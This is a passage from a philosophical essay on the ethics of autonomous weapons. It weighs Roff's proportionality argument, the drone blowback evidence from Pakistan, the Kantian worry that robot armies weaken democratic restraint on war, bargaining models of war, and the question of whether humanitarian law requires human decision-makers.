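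Roff asks what A threatens if D defends itself with autonomous weapons instead of soldiers. An ordinary invasion puts the state, its soldiers and its people in imminent danger, and arguments for national defence tend not to distinguish the three. Without the soldiers, the danger to D's people becomes indirect. The robots that A's army destroys at the border are property, and American common law doesn't allow lethal force in defence of property. One of the cases Roff cites, *Katko v. Briney* (1971), involved a crude autonomous weapon. A couple in Iowa had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse, and the court made them compensate a trespasser wounded by the gun.

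This is the weakest part of Roff's argument. A has the same aim whether D guards its border with robots or with infantry. Roff allows in a footnote that A's aggression might even be genocide, and genocide does not become a threat to property when robots are the first line of defence. Phillips replies that Roff has shown only that territorial integrity is the main good in D's calculation.

MacIntosh (2014), in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, agrees that a robot can't act in self-defence, since it has no interests to defend. But people may also use force to protect others or to recover stolen land, and a robot can do that for them. He thinks a defender may also protect the machine itself, because losing an expensive weapon will probably lead to more deaths later.

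The point about property is stronger if A wants only to replace D's government and would kill nobody who did not resist. Hurka gives several reasons why D may fight even then. One is that A threatens to kill people who resist, so their right to life is at stake, but this reason largely disappears if only robots resist. His other reasons don't depend on who does the fighting. For example, millions of people stand to lose their self-government, and an invasion is an attack on their home, where morality allows more defensive force than elsewhere.

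Roff expects the reply that a threat to the state is enough to justify killing. If so, she says, D must show that its rights outweigh all the harm the war will do, including the harm done after the first exchange.

### Counting the later rounds

A state that sends robots and expects to lose nobody is, in Roff's terms, treating war as a game with one round. But the enemy will adapt and the robots may fail, in which case D must choose again, this time between capitulating and sending soldiers. She therefore adds up the relevant benefits (b) and the harms (h) of every round from the first to the last:

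P = Σ [b(Tᵢ) − h(Tᵢ)]

The war is proportionate only if P is at least zero. The figures for later rounds depend on how D responded in the first, so D can't use one estimate of the second round for every weapon it might choose. Roff compares this to a commander who expects an attack on the right flank to drive the enemy back to a rear position, and so tries to get troops there before the fighting starts.

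Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first round brings 10 units of benefit, because the robots stop the invasion, and 2 units of harm. Taken alone, this round easily passes the proportionality test. The second round brings 3 units of benefit and 14 of harm, because A refuses to settle and the fighting spreads. The total is (10 − 2) + (3 − 14) = −3, so a war that looked proportionate after the first round is disproportionate overall.

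Small changes to these numbers reverse the result. If the second round does 11 units of harm instead of 14, the total is zero and the war counts as proportionate. The same happens if the harm stays at 14 but deterrence raises the second-round benefit from 3 to 6. Roff's formula includes later benefits, but she identifies only later harms.

Hurka also says a state must allow for probabilities. If there is a 70 per cent chance of the bad second round, and otherwise the war ends, the expected total is 8 − 0.7 × 11 = 0.3, which passes the proportionality test. At 75 per cent, the total falls to −0.25 and fails it. No foreign ministry can tell a 70 per cent chance from a 75 per cent one, and Blanchard and Taddeo doubt that anyone can reliably calculate across a series of future wars.

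Still, Roff is right that later rounds count. Hurka gives the example of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The invasion gave NATO a just cause for war, but most people think defending the country militarily would have been horribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war. McMahan, in *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, applies the same reasoning to a country under attack. He holds that Ukraine must pay the most careful attention to the risk of nuclear escalation, and that the risk may make it impermissible for Ukraine to achieve all its just goals.

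### Resentment and the arms race

Roff gives two reasons to expect the later rounds to go badly, and the first is resentment. She quotes Albert Camus's remark that when a machine kills in place of a soldier, what is "gained in cleanliness is lost in understanding". Her evidence is the American drone campaign in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Citing a 2012 report by law clinics at Stanford and New York University and a 2013 article in *The Atlantic*, she says the strikes bred animosity and helped terrorist groups recruit. America's adversaries called the drones cowardly and disrespectful. Roff expects a stronger reaction to autonomous weapons, because drones still need people at airstrips near the fighting and autonomous weapons might need nobody there. She says a state that used them, even in self-defence, would be telling the enemy that its people's lives are not worth sending a human to fight.

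Roff argues that hatred then makes the war harder to end, because two sides that distrust and hate each other enough stop negotiating and fight until one is defeated. By her figures, however, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended in a negotiated settlement, while about two-thirds of civil wars ended in surrender or destruction. A and D are states, so on the face of it their war would probably end in talks. Roff says that the hatred that machines provoke would make it more like a civil war, but she offers no separate evidence for this.

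Her second ground is the risk of an arms race. If D fights with autonomous weapons, other countries may conclude that they need them too. She compares this with nuclear war, which many people judged disproportionate partly because fallout would harm neutral countries. The comparison shows that the choice of weapon can bear on the decision to go to war, but an arms race, unlike fallout, depends on what other governments decide.

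Roff describes her arguments as "conjectural in nature", although she thinks there is prima facie evidence for them.

### Newer evidence from Pakistan

The effects of the Pakistan campaign are hard to isolate because the United States may have struck most when militants were already active. Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*, addressed this problem by using data on wind. The Americans launched fewer drone strikes on windy days, and, as MHRC's *Killing to Multiply?* points out, neither strikes nor terrorists change the wind. If terrorism tends to fall after windy days, the drop in strikes is a likely reason. The method assumes that wind affects terrorism only through drone strikes. This is fairly plausible, since the wind readings came from Miran Shah, a town in the border region where the strikes were concentrated, while militants could attack anywhere in the country.

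Mahmood and Jetter estimated that the 420 drone strikes between 2006 and 2016 caused up to 19 per cent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan in those years, with more than 3,000 deaths. An earlier version of their study, *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (2019), gave 16 per cent and 2,964 deaths. A replication, *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reproduced all the published results and found the main ones robust.

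Shah (2018), in *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, found that drone strikes had little effect on militant recruitment in Pakistan or internationally. He relied mainly on 147 interviews in 2015 with adults from North Waziristan, a heavily targeted district. According to his article in Dawn, *Why drone blowback in Pakistan is a myth*, the interviewees included tribal elders, reporters, lawyers, businessmen and local party leaders. These people knew the district well but are not obviously those a militant group would try to recruit. Tahir and Ahmad reject both his assumptions and his findings.

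Both results could be true. Mahmood and Jetter found more attacks in the days and weeks after a strike, and existing members of a group could carry those out in revenge without any new recruits. Other researchers concluded that the strikes suppressed militant violence, so the overall effect remains disputed.

Even if the strikes did increase terrorism, this would support only part of Roff's argument, because the wind method compares drone strikes with no drone strikes. She needs to show that people resent an unmanned attack more than the same attack by a pilot or a platoon. If a missile destroys a family's house, they may not care whether anyone was in the aircraft that fired it. The response in Pakistan was also mixed. Mahmood and Jetter found that after strikes, articles about drones in a leading newspaper expressed more anger but also more positive emotion. None of this research concerns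 a state that has invaded its neighbour and must decide whether to make peace.

### The replies of Phillips and MacIntosh

Phillips answers that every imbalance in war breeds resentment. An army may resent its enemy's greater numbers, better position or cleverer tactics as much as its technology. Most modern wars are already between a state and a much weaker armed group, so autonomous weapons might not make the weaker side hate its enemy much more. MacIntosh similarly says the United States could already fight at very little risk to Americans. He tentatively puts the ratio in Kosovo at 12,000 other deaths for each American death.

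That may be true of a superpower fighting insurgents. But A and D are both states and may be evenly matched. If they are, an all-robot army on one side would create an imbalance that did not exist before.

Phillips also argues that a state with a just cause need not care so much about its opponent's opinions, since justice doesn't require it to appease a wrongdoer. Roff predicts that A's anger will prolong the war, but she never claims that A deserves appeasement. The people who die in the extra months count whether or not that anger is reasonable.

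MacIntosh comes close to conceding that prediction. He rejects the idea that a just fight must be fair, because it would be absurd to insist that the side in the right have a reasonable chance of losing. But he accepts that peace may go better if both sides have suffered and can each feel that they fought well, and that an enemy may resent an opponent more, and fight harder, the more invulnerable that opponent seems. In such a case, he says, it would be better to forgo robots. He calls these considerations practical rather than principled. But proportionality is a test of consequences, so a practical objection can make a war fail it.

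He also considers the worry that an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at will attack civilians instead. He answers that civilians should bear this risk because they are so numerous and widely spread that each one's share is small. That may be fairer to soldiers, but spreading a risk does not reduce the expected number of deaths, which D has to include in Roff's calculation.

On the arms race, Roff adds that if wars become easier, they may also become more frequent. MacIntosh replies that if governments go to war too readily, the fault lies in their failure to imagine the consequences, a lack of policy constraints or the absence of a free press. Phillips agrees, and expects the last-resort criterion and heavy bureaucratic oversight to restrain the large, stable democracies most likely to build such weapons. This describes how well-governed states ought to behave, whereas Roff is predicting what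 states in general will do. States that are not democracies also want the weapons. Roff's article opens by quoting Dmitry Rogozin, then a Russian deputy prime minister, who said in 2014 that war robots were necessary "so that our boys do not die".

Hurka's own work offers a better reply than either of them gives. He imagines a country under attack from its eastern neighbour. If it defends itself successfully, its western neighbour will see how useful an army is and build a bigger one. The country beyond that will do the same, and eventually those two will fight. Hurka thinks this later war is too remote to weigh heavily against the defender, because the countries that start it are responsible for it. He finds the objection much more persuasive against a state that intervenes in someone else's war.

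This discount could change the verdict in the example with invented numbers. Suppose 6 of the 14 units of second-round harm come from wars that third countries wrongfully start. If those 6 units count for half, the second-round harm counts as 11 units and the war is proportionate.

The right size of the discount is uncertain, and Hurka leaves the question open. If others' wrongdoing removed all of a state's responsibility, no just war could be disproportionate, not even a NATO war over Czechoslovakia. On one intermediate view he considers, the discount applies to choices that only affect how much harm an act does, but not to those that start a new process of harm, such as an arms race. A country may also do nothing wrong by buying robots because its neighbour has them, in which case there is no wrongful choice to discount.

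### Not fighting, or fighting with soldiers

Roff concludes that a state must be willing to risk its people's lives as a first step for its response to be proportionate. She acknowledges that this looks morally perverse, but replies that the objection overlooks how much a proportionality calculation must include. Yet in her decision trees, D chooses between machines and capitulation, and soldiers appear only after the machines have failed. She never works out what would happen if D sent soldiers first.

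Whether a war fought with autonomous weapons is proportionate depends on what it is compared with. In Hurka's example, a war to remove a dictator will kill 10,000 civilians, but the dictator would otherwise kill 100,000, so the relevant fact is that the war saves 90,000 lives. In 2005, Hurka's baseline was doing nothing about the just cause. Mellow (2006), in *Counterfactuals and the proportionality criterion*, argued that the baseline needs a moral qualifier, and Hurka's later chapter includes one, comparing war with the least beneficial course that the state may permissibly take instead. Without the qualifier, the same war would be harder to justify for a state that would otherwise spend the money on its poor than for one that would spend it on tax cuts for the rich.

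If D does not fight, it capitulates and loses its independence, and other would-be aggressors learn that invasion works. For fighting to be disproportionate, Roff's two harms would have to outweigh these consequences, which is hard to believe if A is murderous. This is more plausible if A would take a small territory without bloodshed, but then a war fought with soldiers might well be disproportionate too.

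Roff's argument is stronger if the alternative is fighting with soldiers. Hurka would treat this comparison as part of last resort, which permits a war only if it has a better balance of good over harm than any other way of achieving the same benefits. Roff then needs to show only that the additional resentment and weapons-building would do more harm than the machines prevent by keeping soldiers out of battle, but the harm they prevent is large. *Proportionality and combat trauma* (2024) argues that the calculation must include harm to a state's own soldiers, and that the psychological damage of combat is among the most significant of these harms.

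Suppose a war fought with soldiers brings 10 units of benefit and 6 of harm in the first round, with 4 units of that harm falling on D's own troops. The second round brings 3 units of benefit and 6 of harm, so the war has a net benefit of 1. The table compares this war with the robot war from the earlier example, at three estimates of the second-round harm.

| Second-round harm if machines fight | Total for machines | Compared with not fighting (0) | Compared with soldiers (+1) |
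|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −3 | Fails | Worse |
| 11 | 0 | Passes | Worse |
| 9 | +2 | Passes | Better |

Roff's conclusion holds against both alternatives only in the top row. In the middle row, a war fought with machines alone would be proportionate by itself, but D may not fight that way if it could send soldiers instead.

The result in the bottom row depends on how much soldiers' deaths count. Hurka thinks volunteers' deaths weigh less than civilians', because volunteers accepted the risk of being killed in war, although a state also owes its own soldiers special concern. If harm to D's troops counted for half, the soldiers' war would total plus 3, higher than the machines' war even in that row. But he thinks a state can't have a duty to sacrifice hundreds of its troops in battle to save a few enemy civilians.

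D could also fall outside the case Roff describes by sending a few soldiers along with the robots. She admits that an all-robot defence is unlikely in the near term. MacIntosh imagines putting a man inside the machine and making him just vulnerable enough to need its protection, so that it could fire in his defence. If putting one person at risk were enough to remove the insult Roff describes, D could easily meet her objection. If the resentment comes from how one-sided the killing is, a token soldier would make no difference, but her argument would then apply equally to the NATO pilots over Kosovo, who flew above 15,000 feet, out of reach of anti-aircraft fire.

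## The view that robot armies remove the human cost that restrains democracies

If machines do the fighting, voters lose most of their motive to oppose a war. Many critics of autonomous weapons fear that democracies will then go to war more often and with less cause. Unlike Roff, these critics focus on the country that owns the robots and on wars its government would not otherwise have started.

### Kant's cautious citizens

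The argument usually starts from Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*. Kant held that every state should have a republican constitution, by which he meant representative government with an executive separate from the legislature. One of his reasons was that such states would fight less. If a war needs the citizens' consent, they will be very cautious about starting one, because they will have to fight in it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A monarch who owns the state gives up none of his banquets, hunts or country houses, so he can treat war as "a pleasure party for the most trivial reasons".

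A robot army would relieve citizens only of the fighting, but in modern democracies the other burdens of war are often light already. Kant saw how this could happen, and he wanted states to abolish standing armies eventually and to stop borrowing for war, since credit lets a government fight now and collect the taxes much later. Today's democracies have professional armies and borrow heavily. Most of their citizens will never fight, and if the enemy is weak and far away, there will be no damage at home to repair. These citizens' main remaining reason for restraint is distress at the deaths of soldiers they have never met. Robots would remove this motive, which is weaker than the fear for oneself that Kant had in mind.

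Kant also thought that citizens had a right to be consulted about war. In his *Philosophy of Law*, excerpted in Liberty Fund's *Kant believed that citizens must give their free consent via their representatives*, he argues that a state uses its subjects' property and lives to make war, so they must consent to each declaration through their representatives. A robot army weakens this claim too, because the state then uses only their property. Benbaji's account gives citizens a better claim to be consulted, since a government that sends robots still fights in their name.

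### From burdens to body bags

The philosopher Peter Asaro applied the argument to robots in 2008. He observes, in a passage that Blanchard and Taddeo quote, that when citizens disagree about whether a war is worth fighting, a democratic government has to campaign for it, and the expected number of dead soldiers is central to the campaign. Governments have therefore learned to prefer relatively safe ways of fighting and to buy technology that makes fighting even safer. He thinks one of the strongest moral objections to robot soldiers is the fear that they will help leaders "take an unwilling nation into war".

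In *Killing Made Easy*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) makes the same point about the United States. He says that the political effect of body bags has been a major check on American military action since the Vietnam War. He mentions the "Dover test", which asks how much the number of dead will hurt a government's chances of re-election. It is named after the air force base in Delaware that receives the coffins of soldiers killed abroad. If no coffins arrive, he expects citizens to care much less about a distant war, except for what it costs them in tax. But he also calls robots a great defensive weapon against roadside bombs and says that commanders have a moral responsibility to protect their troops.

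Asaro (2010), in *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, cites American drone strikes in Pakistan as a case where unmanned weapons made force politically possible. The United States was not at war with Pakistan. Without drones, it would have had to get Pakistan's open consent, extend the Afghan war across the border, violate Pakistani sovereignty in an act of war, or risk losing pilots and commandos in secret raids. He saw no political will in either country for open intervention. Drones let the United States strike anyway, and Pakistani officials criticised the strikes in public while apparently tolerating them.

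In a book on drone warfare, John Kaag and Sarah Kreps connect drones explicitly to Kant. According to Technology and Society's review, *Drone Warfare (War and Conflict in the Modern World)*, they begin with the idea that leaders who answer to citizens are wary of military adventures because war takes lives and money. Drones undermine this accountability because soldiers rarely die. Another review, *Drone Warfare*, reports that they call this "a loophole in Kant's democratic peace theory". They also think that Congress and the courts have failed to supervise the strikes. Polls suggest that most Americans support drone warfare even if they know little about it, so the public consents but has little reason to be cautious.

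Sauer and Schörnig, in *Killer Drones*, argue that the interests and norms that supposedly make democracies peaceful also make unmanned weapons attractive to them, and that relying on these weapons may make democracies more warlike. The Belfer Center's *Democracy and Necessity* calls drones "democratic weapons", because a state that values every citizen must not send people to die in a war it could win without them. If this is right, the public's dislike of casualties can't be a permanent check on war, because it gives governments a reason to develop weapons that avoid casualties.

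Dictators need enough people willing to carry out their orders. Asaro warns that robots could let smaller groups dominate larger populations, or commit genocide with fewer human collaborators. He attributes to Hannah Arendt the view that robot armies might therefore be more insidious than atomic weapons. This danger doesn't depend on voters, and it might be greater than the danger that democracies will go to war more readily.

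### Where the chain could break

The argument about democracies has four steps: machines reduce a country's own casualties, lower casualties weaken public resistance to war, weaker resistance gives leaders more freedom to act, and leaders with more freedom start more wars. A critic could accept one step and still reject the next.

A country's casualties fall only if machines replace its soldiers and the enemy can't hurt it in some other way. Walsh and Schulzke note in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) that drones reduce losses most when the opponent can neither shoot them down nor easily inflict other losses. Most of the militant groups the United States has attacked since 2002 fit that description, but a country with long-range missiles could answer a robot invasion by striking cities.

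Lower casualties would weaken public resistance only if voters had been resisting mainly because of casualties. They may also object to the expense, the deaths of foreign civilians or the likelihood of failure. Walsh and Schulzke describe a large body of research in which people weigh such concerns against a war's purpose, so a war with no clear purpose might stay unpopular even if none of the country's soldiers died. Survey experiments can test this by describing the same mission with and without soldiers at risk.

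Robot armies give leaders more freedom to go to war only if public opinion was holding them back. A reluctant cabinet, a hostile legislature or an ally that refuses the use of its bases would still stop them. Machines can make an ally's refusal matter less, since Walsh and Schulzke say that drones reduce the need for large forward bases and so for allies. Walzer, in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, thinks that low military risks and political costs tempt governments to use drones more and to relax the rules for using them. He believes American presidents did relax the rules, without public debate. Schleusener quotes the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, who finds that reduced risk creates a "moral hazard", meaning that leaders take more chances when they don't have to endanger their own personnel.

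Whether leaders under less restraint start more wars depends partly on what they would otherwise have done. A government that can kill a militant commander with a drone may strike where it would once have done nothing, as Asaro thinks happened in Pakistan. It may also strike where it would once have invaded, which would mean more attacks but fewer large wars, and perhaps fewer deaths. Leaders would also go to war only if threats alone failed to get them what they wanted, and political scientists have a model of when that happens.

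### A bargaining model of cheaper war

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Walsh and Schulzke call the set of such settlements the bargaining range, and its size depends on how much the two sides would lose by fighting.

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would cost A 20 and B 15. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. A will accept any share of 40 or more, and B will concede up to 75. The range of settlements both would accept is 35 wide, the sum of the two costs.

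If A replaces its soldiers with robots and its cost falls to 5, fighting is worth 55 to A, so it will accept no less than 55. Suppose A now holds 50. Before it had robots, it would have lost 10 by going to war, but it would now gain 5. A peaceful bargain still exists, however. If B hands over another 10, A has 60, which is better than the 55 it expects from war, and B keeps 40, which is better than the 25 it expects.

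| Who has robots | A's cost | B's cost | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 20 | 15 | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| A only | 5 | 15 | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| Both sides | 5 | 5 | 55 | 65 | 10 |

Walsh and Schulzke contrast drones with nuclear weapons, which may have prevented wars by making them enormously destructive and so widening the range. Robots narrow the range, but as long as any of it remains, the model predicts that B will give way without a war. If A has no right to the extra 10, it has committed an injustice by threatening war, even though nobody has died.

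Something else has to go wrong for war to follow, and *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) describes three possibilities identified by the political scientist James Fearon. The simplest is that the two sides cannot divide what they both want. Fearon gives this little weight because one side can usually pay the other, as the United States paid Spain for the Philippines. The cost of war matters more for the other two, which concern what each side knows and whether it can keep a promise.

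B may not know that A now has little to lose from war, and A has reason to claim this even if it isn't true. Suppose A demands 60, and B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A would fight. If B gives in, it keeps 40. If it refuses, it has a 70 per cent chance of keeping 50 and a 30 per cent chance of a war worth 25 to B, for an average of 42.5. B does better on average by refusing, but if A was serious, the result is a war that leaves both sides worse off than the deal would have.

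The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Suppose A still puts its chance of victory at 60 per cent, but B thinks A's new machines are overrated and puts A's chance at 35. B expects 65 − 15 = 50 from war, so it will concede no more than 50. When war cost A 20, both could accept the existing division. Now A wants at least 55, so no deal is possible. In general, with a prize of 100, a bargain is possible as long as the two estimates differ by fewer percentage points than the sum of the costs, which was 35 and is now 20. Two governments could easily differ by 25 points about weapons that have never been used in a war.

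The remaining danger is that A can't commit itself to a settlement. If A is still building robots and will have a 90 per cent chance of winning next year, it will expect 90 − 5 = 85 from war then, leaving B with at most 15. B, the country without the robots, expects 25 from fighting now, so it may attack first. If war still cost A 20, A would settle next year for as little as 70, and B could hope to keep 30 by waiting.

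Lowering the costs of war therefore leaves less room for error, but whether anyone makes the error depends on other things. The model also treats each country as one person with one set of costs, whereas Kant was concerned with who within the country bears them. In his argument, a monarch suffers almost nothing from war because his subjects bear the losses. A republic gives the decision to the people who would suffer, so their expected losses weigh against going to war. Robots weaken that restraint by reducing those losses, so A's citizens do suffer less, while the monarch's subjects did not. In either case, the deaths of B's people restrain A only if they affect what A's leaders or voters want.

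### Why a cheap war may not stay cheap

Gartzke predicts that as machines replace people, conflict will become "more frequent, but less definitive". He explains why with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight a war by computer simulation, and the citizens the computer lists as casualties walk into disintegration booths and die. This war would show how much each planet is willing to suffer, but not which has the stronger army. Because neither side in a battle between robots has risked what it values most, the outcome reveals little about how much either side cares, though it does show whose machines are better.

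This makes the bluffing problem worse. A government that sends 20,000 soldiers to a border shows that it takes a dispute seriously, but sending robots may show only that it can afford them. The other side is therefore more likely to mistake a serious demand for a bluff and refuse it. If fighting starts, the weaker side has reason to hold out in the hope that its opponent doesn't care enough to continue, and the opponent has little reason to settle quickly because its losses are small.

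Gartzke and Sharkey also raise the worry that MacIntosh considers, that an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at will attack civilians instead. The burden that Kant thought would restrain citizens would then return, but only after they had approved the war. Citizens who foresaw this would have reason to be cautious from the start, but a government campaigning for the war would be unlikely to draw attention to it.

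### Last resort and the wars nobody can count

Blanchard and Taddeo think these worries are serious but are not objections under *jus ad bellum*. They reply to Asaro and Sharkey that last resort binds political leaders whatever weapons they have. If a leader abandons promising talks because robots put fewer soldiers at risk, the war is unjust, just as it would have been with infantry. The leader is at fault, and a leader's failure to obey the criterion does not change what it requires.

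They are right that cheap weapons don't make an unjust war just. But Asaro and Sharkey mainly ask whether states should develop the weapons, and the answer depends partly on how leaders will behave. Even if the criteria for going to war stay the same, states may have reason to forgo weapons that make leaders more likely to violate them.

Blanchard and Taddeo partly accept this view, agreeing that technology can affect a leader's judgement about last resort. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who describes how Western planners had come to imagine quick wars with few casualties by the mid-1990s. A leader who believes in such a war may sincerely conclude that the diplomatic alternatives are worse. That leader has misapplied the criterion of last resort rather than ignored it, so telling leaders to obey it more faithfully won't help.

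Blanchard and Taddeo doubt that anyone can calculate proportionality across a series of future wars, and this doubt also applies to the fear that wars will become more frequent. To support it, they borrow an argument that Walzer made against the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who said that the kindest thing in war is to end it quickly. Walzer answered that breaking the rules may shorten a war if the enemy can't do the same, but if both sides fight with less restraint over a series of wars, there is no general rule about whether those wars will be shorter or longer.

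This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know the total. It is weaker against a critic who claims only that leaders will be more willing to fight, since people can know that a lower price increases demand without knowing by how much. The uncertainty also counts against defenders of the weapons, who can't show that the soldiers saved will outnumber the people killed in additional wars.

Blanchard and Taddeo also warn against confusing precision with proportionality. Precision is a fixed property of a weapon, such as a small blast radius, while *ad bellum* proportionality is a judgement about a whole war, so a very accurate weapon can still be used in a pointless war. They criticise defenders of drones who called drone warfare more proportionate by comparing it with the Second World War, in which the Allies deliberately bombed civilians. Their argument is convincing, but it applies mainly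 to people who favour the weapons because they are accurate, and Sharkey's worry about body bags does not depend on accuracy.

Blanchard and Taddeo's most ambitious claim is that autonomous weapons will change what war is, so that nobody can compare the number of wars before and after. They therefore ask critics who warn of a rush to war, "rush to what?" Walzer wrote that nuclear weapons "explode the theory of just war", because the theory assumed that armies could at least in principle spare civilians. Drones raised a similar difficulty, because if war is a contest in which both sides run risks, killing by people in no danger may not be war and may need its own rules.

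Asaro's example from Pakistan supports them to some extent, since a count of declared wars would have missed hundreds of strikes. But counting attacks and deaths instead avoids the problem. If governments kill more people because machines have made killing politically easier, it hardly matters to those people whether scholars call it war. Blanchard and Taddeo themselves say their arguments do not make autonomous weapons acceptable or show that the feared outcome will never happen.

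### The duty to protect soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser replies more directly. In 2010 he defended remotely piloted drones with his principle of unnecessary risk, which says that a state should not expose its soldiers to danger that does nothing to help achieve a just aim. Under this principle, a commander who can clear a minefield with a machine should not send a platoon. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that Strawser sees drones as only the latest of many weapons, after spears, guns, tanks and planes, that have moved soldiers further from harm.

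Strawser's principle applies only if the war is just, so it doesn't justify using robots to start an unjust one. It also applies to one war at a time. Suppose a country would fight one war if it had to send soldiers, losing 1,000 of them and killing 600 foreigners, but three wars if it had robots, losing nobody and killing 600 foreigners in each. Total deaths would rise from 1,600 to 1,800. The principle would still support using robots in each of the three wars that was just, because it doesn't account for robots having led to two of them.

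A follower of Kant might say that the risk to soldiers is necessary because it makes governments hesitate before going to war. The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman find this reasoning repugnant. They argue that if a state gives up an available protection to make its leaders more reluctant to fight, it treats the people it endangers as hostages, "mere means to pressure political leaders".

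Kevin Jon Heller, who quotes them, adds in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the pressure falls on the wrong people. He points out that if a ban on autonomous weapons fails to deter an aggressor, the aggressor's soldiers will suffer from the lack of robots, but its leaders will not. A ban would also apply to states acting in self-defence. Heller gives the example of Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival and would have to put people in danger even if machines could take their place.

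The hostage objection is very strong against telling an invaded country to leave its robots in storage, but weaker against a treaty that all sides accept in peacetime. Under such a treaty, soldiers would face more danger in any war but be less likely to be sent to one, and they might reasonably prefer that. This depends on whether the treaty prevents wars and whether the other side keeps to it, since Ukraine would have gained little from a promise that Russia broke.

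### Whether robots differ from other safe weapons

Heller nevertheless considers the effect on decisions to go to war the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. He thinks they will almost certainly make it easier for democracies to fight, and remarks that people at home "do not care when robots come home in pieces". But he objects that the same argument would equally support banning high-altitude bombers, remotely piloted drones, long-range rocket launchers and even sniper rifles, all of which let soldiers fight from greater safety. Robert Sparrow, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, concedes that the concern applies to many means of fighting at a distance.

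Heller also thinks critics have left out half of their own argument, because research suggests that the deaths of foreign civilians reduce support for a war too. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to obey humanitarian law better than soldiers do, so they would remove this restraint as well. But every weapon more accurate than its predecessor has had the same effect. Anyone who wants to preserve the restraint would have to persuade states to give up most of the weapons they have developed in the past century, which he calls a Sisyphean task.

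Autonomous weapons may still add something new. Older weapons usually involved a compromise. Walsh and Schulzke point out that bomber crews were safer at high altitude but hit their targets less reliably, so a government had to choose between protecting its pilots and protecting the civilians below. Drones largely removed that choice in the air. But they can't search a town or guard a road, so governments that want to take and hold territory still have to send soldiers, whose deaths voters notice.

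Autonomy could change this on the ground. Sharkey observes that remotely controlled robots need many support staff and that one soldier can't operate several alone, whereas military planners want one soldier to be able to launch a large robot attack. Gartzke expects automation to benefit ground forces most and suggests that it could reverse the modern decline in wars over territory. If he is right, autonomous weapons would make invasion and occupation politically easy, which bombers and drones have not done. That is a reason to treat autonomous weapons differently from sniper rifles, although it applies much more to robot infantry than to an autonomous interceptor on a ship.

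Heller ends by calling the problem a tragedy, in the sense of a conflict between two right aims. In his view, it is right to make war more humane and even more right to abolish it, but the more humane war becomes, the harder it will be to abolish. His argument assumes that wars terrible enough to shock people would eventually lead them to give up war. The two world wars led to new laws and institutions but did not end war.

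### When cheap force makes a rescue possible

Kant's citizens refuse wars in which they would lose more than they gain, whether or not those wars are just. They might support an aggressive war that promised cheap oil and an easy victory, while a war to save strangers from massacre offers them little except the satisfaction of having helped. Suppose that voters value such a rescue at 10, in the units of the bargaining model. They will oppose it if their losses would be 20 and support it if their losses would be 5. They will make the same choices about a foolish war that they value at 10.

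Fear of casualties has stopped governments from sending troops to rescue civilians. Eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, and the United States withdrew from Somalia within six months. When the genocide in Rwanda began in April 1994, the United States did not send troops to stop it, partly because of the memory of Somalia. A president might have found it easier to send machines that could guard a church full of refugees. Whether replacing soldiers with machines does more good than harm therefore depends on which wars the fear of casualties prevents, and the argument from Kant gives no reason to think that those wars are mostly unjust.

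NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999 is the standard example of a rescue that low risk made possible. Yugoslav forces were attacking Kosovo's Albanian population. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without the Security Council's authorisation and lost nobody in combat. Yugoslav forces then withdrew from Kosovo, and most of the Albanians they had driven out were able to return. President Clinton was unwilling to use ground troops, so NATO plausibly would not have intervened without a safe way of fighting.

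Critics use the same war to argue the opposite. Blanchard and Taddeo cite Walzer's argument that planners who believed they could almost eliminate their own casualties came to think they should, and so they bombed from heights that shifted too much of the risk to civilians. They also cite a critic who thinks the war failed the test of last resort, a failure that Asaro and Sharkey would predict. Sharkey notes that some people described the campaign as policing, but police may not accept the deaths of bystanders as a side effect of an arrest.

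The bombing also did little to protect people on the ground while it lasted. Yugoslav forces expelled hundreds of thousands of Albanians after it began, and aircraft at 15,000 feet could not keep paramilitary units out of villages. Ground robots might have been able to, without endangering the soldiers whom NATO's governments were unwilling to risk. But the robots would have had to distinguish a farmer with a rifle from a paramilitary at close range, among the civilians they were sent to protect.

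## Whether humanitarian law requires a human decision-maker

A robot guarding a village in Kosovo would have had to make judgements that international humanitarian law (IHL) has always left to soldiers. Some lawyers think the robot would comply with IHL if it made them as well as a good soldier would. Others think IHL requires a person to make certain judgements, however well a machine performs. They often say that IHL is anthropocentric, or centred on human beings, but the word is used for three different claims, and not all of them support this conclusion.

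### Three senses of "anthropocentric"

International humanitarian law (IHL) gives duties to people. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions an attacker must take and addresses several of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must do everything feasible to check that a target is military and choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm to a minimum. Nobody in the debate seriously disputes that a missile can't owe these duties. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva, places the obligations of IHL on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". But people often use equipment to carry out their duties. A pilot who has to verify a target may rely on an infrared camera, so giving the duty to the pilot doesn't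 settle how much of the work a machine may do.

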